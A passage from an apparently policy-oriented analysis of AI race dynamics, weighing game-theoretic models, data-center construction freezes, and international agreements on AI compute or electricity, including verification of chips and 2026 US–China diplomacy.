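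In a stag hunt, the right choice depends on how much each country trusts the other. If A thinks B will restrict with probability p, it can expect:

restricting: 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

building: 2.5p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Restricting is better if p is above two thirds. Less trust is enough if mutual building is much worse than mutual restriction. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and value mutual restraint at 10 and mutual racing at 1. If a lone racer gets 2 and a country that abstains alone gets 0, as their argument implies, each side needs to be only 11% sure of the other. (Read in the usual order, their own table has those last two payoffs the wrong way round.)

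Some governments fit neither table. A government that sees AI as an ordinary profitable industry may prefer that both countries build, so competition isn't forcing it into an outcome it dislikes. If a government cares only about its own strained grid, it may want to restrict AI regardless of what its rival does, because the rival's data centers don't draw power from that grid.

### Which beliefs fit which table

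Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when each game applies. In their model, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each can proceed normally or accelerate by neglecting safety. The first to succeed gets W and the other gets R. If one country accelerates and the other doesn't, the careful one still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If anyone accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

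(0.5 − x) × (W − R) > c

The left side is the gain from accelerating against a careful rival. If W is 10, R is 2 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Both countries accelerate if they estimate the danger at less than 2.4. If they estimate it at more than that, they are in a coordination game like the stag hunt.

The prisoner's dilemma fits the belief that the winner takes nearly everything, that rushing greatly improves the odds of winning, and that the danger is modest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that states care more about relative capability than about absolute safety. The stag hunt fits the belief that even a country that built AI alone could easily lose control of it.

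Mutual restraint can be stable even if catastrophe is unlikely. According to the blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, it becomes stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W ÷ (W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad a catastrophe would be. The threshold is 50% if the two are equal and 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

The post also correctly points out that this threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, but that does affect how much trust restraint requires. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, then by the post's formulas each country must be 44% sure that the other will hold back. If losing is five times as bad, each must be 71% sure. Fear of a rival can therefore prevent restraint even when both sides would prefer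 it.

A large lead changes the calculation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader and a laggard who each either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause for maximum safety. When the two are level, the stakes are winner-takes-all and there is little technical uncertainty, their formulas give three results:

- Both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.
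- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

Now suppose the leader would win an all-out race 88% of the time. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses out of self-interest even though the laggard races. If it pauses, it still wins 62% of the time, because its head start outweighs the delay. A construction freeze is riskier for the leader than this single-round model suggests, because a long freeze would keep shrinking the lead.

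### Is the rival really racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, revise a prisoner's dilemma much like the one above. They lower the payoff for mutual racing because a race makes war and loss of control more likely. They also lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. But 3 is also the payoff for mutual restraint, so in their revised table racing still never leaves a country worse off than restraint. Their case against racing therefore also depends on their claims that cooperation has benefits of its own and that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They don't say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

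In their view, there was no race to AGI in 2025. Governments were spending little on the most advanced systems, researchers moved between countries, and developers published many of the best models openly. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's rhetoric nor its known investments suggested it was racing to build AGI.

China now plans to spend heavily on data centers, which changes that picture somewhat. But Beijing also told its companies to hold off buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which it would hardly have done if it put speed above everything else. It seems to want independence from American suppliers at least as much as it wants to win quickly. Chinese officials have better grounds for thinking that America is racing, since the title of the White House's 2025 AI plan begins with "Winning the Race."

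A government that expects an AI race may cause one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option gave faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but each use added to the player's own risk, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players' early choices, their opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, so appetite for risk did not fully explain them. The risk in the experiment was private, whereas an AI catastrophe could hit both countries, and governments may not behave like volunteers. Still, the result suggests that talk of falling behind can make competitors less careful.

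The race may also create dangers even if the technology works as intended. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Such a war could destroy the Taiwanese chip factories that both sides depend on.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

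A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, then each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Two bitter rivals with μ = 1 each choose 1 ÷ (1 × 2) = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The paper's formulas give these chances for other cases with μ = 1:

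| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In an AI race, more teams and more hostility between them usually make a disaster more likely. A freeze that pushed American companies abroad wouldn't necessarily add competitors, since the same few companies would own much of the capacity that moved.

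Surprisingly, knowledge makes disaster more likely, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to take risks than one that doesn't know where it stands. The danger is much lower when skill matters more than skimping on safety, but full knowledge can then be the worst case. With μ = 4 and two bitter rivals, the chance of disaster is 0% if neither team knows any capabilities, 8% if each knows only its own, and 23% if each knows both.

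When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.6 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.3, the chance rises to 70%. This gives people who worry about AI safety a reason to oppose a freeze by the leader alone. If the United States stopped building for two years and then resumed the race with a smaller lead, it might take fewer precautions than if it had never stopped.

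But the teams in this model can't stop, and no disaster is worse for them than losing to a bitter enemy. Someone who thinks human extinction would be far worse than Chinese dominance should expect more caution than the table suggests. The model also assumes that the leader uses its lead to improve safety. If the leader would use a larger lead only to get further ahead, a freeze would not use up any lead that would have gone toward safety.

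### Three assumptions behind deregulating for security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Abiri asks whether weakening safety rules would help a country win an AI race, leaving aside whether there is one. He argues that this "Regulation Sacrifice" makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows development a lot, and getting ahead adds more security than losing the safeguards takes away. He thinks all three assumptions are wrong.

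#### Does a lead last?

Abiri's main evidence is a public ranking in which users compare models' answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 but by only 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure as China. He explains that methods spread through open models, leaks and researchers who change jobs, and that better algorithms make it much cheaper to catch up.

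The evidence from 2026 supports him in part. 80,000 Hours estimates that American models still lead by only about six and a half months. Nvidia's lead over Huawei is several years, because nobody can copy a chip factory the way they can copy a model's answers.

#### Does regulation cost much speed?

Abiri argues that clear rules can save time. A British program that let financial companies test products under supervision cut average approval time by 40%. Companies that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though they may have been stronger to begin with. He also cites studies finding that environmental standards encourage innovation.

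Some of Abiri's own examples suggest that safety rules can slow developers. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they assessed its security, which is almost as long as the current gap between Chinese and American models. Abiri notes that later approvals took only weeks once companies knew what to submit, and he accepts that badly designed rules can be very costly. His evidence shows that safety rules don't have to slow developers much, though they sometimes do.

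#### Does getting ahead make a country safer?

Abiri says a country that races without safeguards exposes itself to disinformation and cyberattacks now, to biological weapons within a few years, and eventually to systems that no one controls. A rival may also copy whatever the country rushes to develop. Leamer himself mentions that the White House accuses Beijing of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to steal American AI. If those campaigns succeed, faster American progress also speeds up China's.

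Nobody can yet measure a restriction's net effect on security, since it depends mostly on attacks and accidents that haven't happened. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and develop defenses against AI-enabled attacks, whichever country is ahead. These steps don't require knowing the net effect, and a country that restricted data centers could take them too, although some of the defenses would need computing power.

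### A short lead at a critical time

Abiri concedes that dropping safety rules might be rational if even one year of superiority were decisive. Some people believe a few months could be enough. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind."

The argument is that AI may start to speed up AI research, so that the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a six-month lead is a factor of about 1.4. If automated research shortened the doubling time to one month, the same lead would be a factor of 64. That past leads vanished quickly is only weak evidence against this, because the follower would be trying to catch a leader whose progress was speeding up.

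Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a lead would bring lasting control. A rival could steal the leading model, sabotage the data centers or attack them with missiles before the leader could use its advantage. Very rapid progress also makes it harder for the leader to control its own AI. Katzke and Futerman make the related argument that a rival will keep up if its spying works and may feel it has to attack if it doesn't.

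These objections make a permanent victory less likely, but they don't show that it is safe to be behind. Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might build anyway. In it, the government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, while holding back carries a 20% chance that China builds it first, which would lead either to the same loss of control or to Chinese dominance. If the government considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build. It should hold back only if it can get the chance of China building first below 10%, for instance because its restraint makes China less eager or because China can't get enough chips.

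How much harm a freeze does here depends on when the critical period comes. Data centers take a long time to build, so a freeze on new projects would hardly change a country's computing capacity over the next few months. A freeze that spared approved projects would take effect slowly, since most of the American capacity that Rystad expects by 2030 needs no further approval. A freeze that also stopped work in progress, like the one in the federal bill, would reduce capacity much sooner. In either case, a government that lifted the freeze during a crisis couldn't make up for two years of missing construction in a few weeks.

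### Limits on construction are not safety rules

Abiri's argument is weaker when applied to a construction freeze because all his examples are rules that let developers go ahead once they comply. A company can test a model for dangerous abilities and then release it, but a freeze would stop it from opening a new data center. Compute is also a direct input to AI development, so losing it slows development almost by definition. Moonshot, for example, expects much longer gaps between its major releases if it loses its overseas chips. An American company with far more chips would also slow down, though less at first.

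A freeze also does less than a safety rule to prevent any particular harm, because it requires no testing and leaves existing models in use. Its safety benefit is the extra time it could give researchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. A freeze that slowed American developers would give researchers longer, unless Chinese developers overtook the American ones in the meantime. That might not happen quickly, since slower progress in America would leave Chinese developers with less to distill.

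An open-ended freeze that covered half-finished sites and chip replacement would slow the leading country for years, and that country would not know what its rival would do. Fear of the rival is a serious argument against such a freeze, at least for a government that thinks a lead could be decisive. It is a much weaker argument against making data centers pay for their grid connections or use less power when electricity is short, because those rules add little to the cost of a data center full of expensive chips and let the country keep adding compute.

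If the United States added no AI compute for a year, it would still be well ahead of China, even if China's compute kept growing at its recent pace.

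## Would an international agreement on AI compute or energy solve the problem?

If every country with much AI compute adopted the same limits, displaced projects would have few places to go and no rival could gain an advantage by building while others held back. But the agreement would work only if governments joined, complied and let others verify their compliance. For three decades, economists have studied why governments refuse to join such agreements, mostly with climate treaties in mind.

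### Why countries stay out of costly agreements

There is no world government to force a country to sign a treaty or stop it from leaving. So in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties countries would keep out of self-interest alone. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

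A simplified version of his argument has ten identical countries. Each country that restricts a polluting activity loses 5 and gives all ten countries, including itself, a benefit of 2. If all ten restrict, each gets 10 × 2 − 5 = 15. A country that restricts alone gets 2 − 5 = −3, so it won't. The smallest group that gains from restricting together has three members, who get 3 × 2 − 5 = 1 each. The group is stable because if one country left, the other two would each get 2 × 2 − 5 = −1 and would stop restricting too. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it gets 3 × 2 = 6 outside the treaty and would get 4 × 2 − 5 = 3 inside it. The treaty therefore has only three members, and this would be true even if there were a hundred countries.

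If restricting costs 17 instead of 5, a group needs nine members to gain anything, so nine countries join. But full cooperation is then worth only 3 to each country instead of 15. Barrett similarly concludes that a self-enforcing treaty attracts many members only when cooperation achieves little more than each country acting in its own interest.

This logic applies only to benefits that other countries share. If a government restricts AI to relieve its own grid, nobody abroad gets the benefit for free, so the government can act without a treaty. An agreement would only reduce the investment it loses. But a government that wants to protect the climate or slow AI down faces the full free-rider problem that Barrett describes.

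An international agreement would be easier for AI than for climate change in one respect, because two countries matter far more than the rest. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together have about 82% of the AI compute supplied since 2022. If these two made an agreement, each would know that leaving it would end the other's restraint, as in the group of three. That knowledge would keep them in the agreement only if both prefer joint restraint to joint building and each can quickly tell when the other has stopped complying.

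### Charging outsiders for staying out

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way around Barrett's result. Members of a climate club adopt a common minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from nonmembers. Unlike a carbon border adjustment, the tariff applies even to clean products, because its purpose is to make staying out more expensive than joining.

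In the ten-country example, joining leaves an outsider 3 worse off (it loses 5 and gains 2 from its own participation), however many countries have already joined. Any penalty above 3 for staying out therefore brings in all ten. In Nordhaus's simulation of 15 regions, climate agreements without penalties achieved very little, while small tariffs on non-members sustained a large club that cut emissions substantially. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs.

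Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, tested the idea in a more detailed model of world trade. They found that carbon border taxes alone hardly reduce global emissions, but that a climate club could achieve 33% to 68% of the reduction possible under an ideal global policy. The club's success depends heavily on which countries start it, because the threat of a tariff is weak when it comes from a small market.

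### Ozone and shipping

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 comes closest to a successful club. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early members didn't risk cutting back alone. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members from 1990 and stop selling to them from 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of products containing CFCs. Non-members could avoid these bans by obeying the same limits. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

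Other conditions helped the trade bans on CFCs work. Rich countries paid for poorer ones to switch, and the poorer ones got ten extra years to do it. Chemical companies were already developing substitutes. American officials estimated that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if no other country cut CFCs, so the largest consumer had little reason to free-ride. AI has no comparable substitute, and a government that restricts it gives up something it wants.

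Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, and decided this was impractical. An AI club would have the same difficulty with goods designed with AI from non-member countries.

An international agreement can stall when the largest economy opposes it, as happened with the plan to charge ships for their carbon emissions. Owners can register a ship in almost any country, so they can easily escape a rule that only some countries adopt. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, planned to solve this by letting ports enforce the rule on all large ships, wherever they were registered. Owners whose fuel was too carbon-intensive would have paid $100 to $380 per tonne of excess emissions. In April 2025 countries approved the plan by 63 votes to 16. Before the final vote that October, the United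 States threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and countries voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

The United States threatened to penalize countries for joining, the reverse of how a climate club works. Penalties favor the side with the larger market, which may not be the side that wants the agreement. A group of countries that tried to limit AI over American objections could expect similar threats.

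### Which countries would an AI agreement need?

Few countries supply what a large AI data center needs:

| Country | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| United States | About 72% of AI compute, Nvidia's chip designs and the largest cloud companies |
| China | About 10% of AI compute, its own chip industry and most of the world's rare-earth magnets |
| Taiwan | Factories that make most of the advanced AI chips |
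| South Korea | Most of the high-bandwidth memory |
| Netherlands | The only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines |
| Germany | The mirrors inside those machines |
| Japan | Chip-making equipment and chemicals |

Chipmaking machines are hard to move in secret. Shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Taiwan would be difficult to include in a treaty because Beijing claims the island and would be very unlikely to accept it as a party. An arrangement with the United States would probably have to cover Taiwan's factories instead.

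China's membership would reduce leakage less than one might think. With the elasticities used earlier (ε = 2 and η = 1), leakage from a small American cut is 36%, since 28% of AI compute is outside the United States. If China took part too, only 18% would be outside:

leakage rate = (2 × 0.18) ÷ (2 × 0.18 + 1) = 26%

If the members also kept most new chips from outsiders, so that ε fell to 0.5, leakage would be about 8%. The chip suppliers therefore matter more for leakage than China does. China's signature still matters because the United States is unlikely to hold back for long while its rival builds.

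Withholding chips is a more precise penalty than a tariff, because a country outside the agreement can't profit from displaced data centers without chips. Members could also refuse to service outsiders' chip-making machines, or deny them access to members' cloud companies and best models. The export ban in the American moratorium bill would work this way, since it exempts countries that pass comparable laws, but so far the United States would be the only member.

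Existing export controls give China no reason to restrict its AI companies, because doing so would not get it better chips. The controls also encourage China to use its own leverage. It has suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the new chip rules in November, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports.

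### Limiting electricity or limiting computing

An agreement could cap the electricity that AI data centers use or the computing they do. These limits drift apart as chips improve. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips do about 40% more computing per unit of electricity each year. Suppose a country may use 10 GW for AI, and its compute today is 1:

| Years after the cap | Compute if operators replace all chips every year | Compute if they replace a fifth each year |
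|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 3.1 |

Replacing every chip each year would be far too expensive, so the last column is more realistic. Even then, compute triples in five years without any extra electricity. It could grow faster with Nvidia's Rubin chips, whose advertised gain is far above this trend. To hold compute constant, the parties would have to lower the cap in gigawatts every year and agree each time on how much chips had improved.

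Under a fixed cap on compute, electricity use would fall as operators switched to more efficient chips. If they kept replacing all their chips, the same computing would need 19% as much power after five years (1 ÷ 5.4). In practice electricity use would fall more slowly, because companies that couldn't expand would have little reason to scrap chips that still worked. A year's electricity for a megawatt of equipment costs about $0.6 million at $70 per megawatt-hour, while new chips for it cost tens of millions.

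AI can keep improving under either cap. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given AI task falls at least tenfold a year. If chips contribute a factor of only 1.4, better software and smaller models must contribute the remaining factor of about 7. So under a fixed compute cap, companies could still run roughly seven times as many of the same tasks after a year. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) therefore restricts research on AI algorithms as well as the amount of computing in a training run.

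The choice of unit also affects which country gives up more. Equal electricity caps would heavily favor the United States because Nvidia's chips are much more efficient than Huawei's. Equal compute caps would either force the United States to switch off most of its chips or let China build until it caught up. A freeze at present levels would lock in an American lead of about seven to one. China has little reason to accept equal electricity caps or a freeze, and the United States would presumably reject equal compute caps. A workable deal might let China expand its capacity for some years while the United States adds none, which is close to what opponents of a one-sided freeze fear.

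An electricity limit is the natural choice for a country that mainly cares about its grid or the climate, and such a country benefits from the growth in compute. If the aim is to slow AI, the parties need to limit chips or training.

### Checking that others comply

Checking matters because cheating pays only while it goes unnoticed. Take the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier, in which each country gets 3 a year if both restrict, 2 if both build, and 4 if it builds alone. If a country cheats for d years of a ten-year agreement before the other notices and also starts to build, then:

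gain from cheating = (4 − 3) × d

loss afterwards = (3 − 2) × (10 − d)

A country benefits from cheating only if it stays hidden for more than five years. If inspections reveal the cheating within a year, the country gains 1 unit and loses 9. This calculation may overstate how well the treaty would deter cheating, because a cheater could gain a lasting lead.

#### Electricity

Large electricity use is fairly easy to detect. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and utilities keep records of what they deliver. Utilities don't meter on-site generators, but gas turbines and pipelines are also visible from above. It is harder to tell what the electricity is for, since a building full of servers could be running AI or storing video. An inspector with a meter could confirm a site's total use without seeing what it computes, so this check is less intrusive than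 most.

Small sites are a bigger problem. A 20 MW data center holds the equivalent of about 9,500 H100s with equipment like Huawei's at Horinger, and could hold the equivalent of around 40,000 with Nvidia's newest racks. A treaty that ignored sites below 20 MW would therefore exempt more computing each year.

#### Chips

To verify a compute limit, inspectors have to know how many chips a country has, where they are and, if the limit applies only to training, what they are used for. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that chips are easier to control than the other inputs to AI, data and algorithms, because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, while data and algorithms can be copied. The draft treaty of November 2025 would have its members locate existing chips, gather them in known places and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors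 would at first have continuous physical access. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, also draws on research into chips that can verify their own location.

New chips would be easier to count than existing ones. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by more than a fifth of China's estimated total. China could leave much of that amount unregistered, and American inspectors might never find out.

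Cloud companies could do some of the checking. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, they can probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute it has used. They can't confirm what data the customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code. Some of the largest developers also own their data centers, so they would be reporting on themselves.

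Experts disagree about how easily a country could hide forbidden training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in June 2026 that training is far easier to conceal than a missile silo, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday argue in the Mint article that a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to get well past today's best models. Both can be right, because a data center is hard to hide, but its owner could say it was only answering customers' questions.

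In October 2026, a group of researchers including Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday proposed a "hardwired pause", in which chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train advanced models and instead make chips that run approved models efficiently but are impractical for training. As older chips went out of use, inspectors would have less need to monitor each data center. The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday says the chips could be set to run only approved models.

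A hardwired pause would do little to reduce strain on the grid, because companies could keep building data centers for inference. It also depends on controlling every factory that can make training chips, including China's.

Compliance with an agreement on AI compute would be harder to verify than compliance with the Montreal Protocol, because air samples can't show how a country uses its chips. When emissions of one banned CFC rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists detected the rise in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China without needing to inspect factories. The emissions then fell again.

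### What companies and governments want

The best-known proposals of 2026 for slowing AI are about safety, not electricity. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later. The signatories worry that AI systems will increasingly do AI research themselves, while competition keeps any one company from slowing down. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but they want to be able to slow development if necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

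Some supporters of verification technology are wary of energy restrictions. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on this technology so that countries that distrust each other could make a deal. They also say a public backlash might produce badly reasoned policies, including broad bans on new data centers.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing that companies admit outside evaluators and that democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines American legislation that includes risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves AI.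 The outline allows for a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

That wait would save little electricity, because a company could use the same chips to serve customers in the meantime. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wishes Amodei would say whether he'd want a pause that included every relevant country. Amodei's answer would show how much of his objection an agreement with China could remove.

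Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders want to go much further and ban superintelligent AI permanently. Their bill, like Amodei's outline, addresses the danger of losing control of AI.

#### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks but haven't agreed to limit AI. At their September summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that he would rather not open American AI to China while America leads. The agreement six AI companies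 signed with the White House that month isn't legally binding.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side announced a limit on compute, electricity or training.

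China's public statements are more favorable to cooperation. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But Beijing objects to the chip controls that Amodei wants to keep. The state-run Global Times dismissed his September essay as an attempt to contain China, and a foreign ministry spokesperson condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also denies China advanced compute. A club would address this by letting members buy chips within an agreed limit, but neither government has proposed one.

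#### Other countries

In September, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for mandatory testing of advanced models and common safety standards. They asked the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) notes that neither the United States nor China signed, and that the two countries' incident channel has no agreed definition of an incident.

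PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries like India, Japan and Brazil, together with the EU's members, let AI companies into their markets only if they meet common safety rules. The countries' leverage would come from their customers rather than from chips. This could work for testing requirements, since a company can comply and keep selling, but it would work poorly for a limit on electricity, which doesn't change the product that customers buy. Judging by the shipping vote, Washington might also punish countries that tried it.

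Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, he instead proposed a new international body, modeled on the boards that govern world finance, to set AI standards.

An agreement on energy grounds would have to start almost from scratch. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) lists data centers' electricity use and carbon emissions first among the reasons people might want a slowdown, so some voters who care about energy might support a safety treaty. A treaty that limited the total number of chips would also hold down electricity use, but one that limited only training would leave companies free to build data centers for inference.
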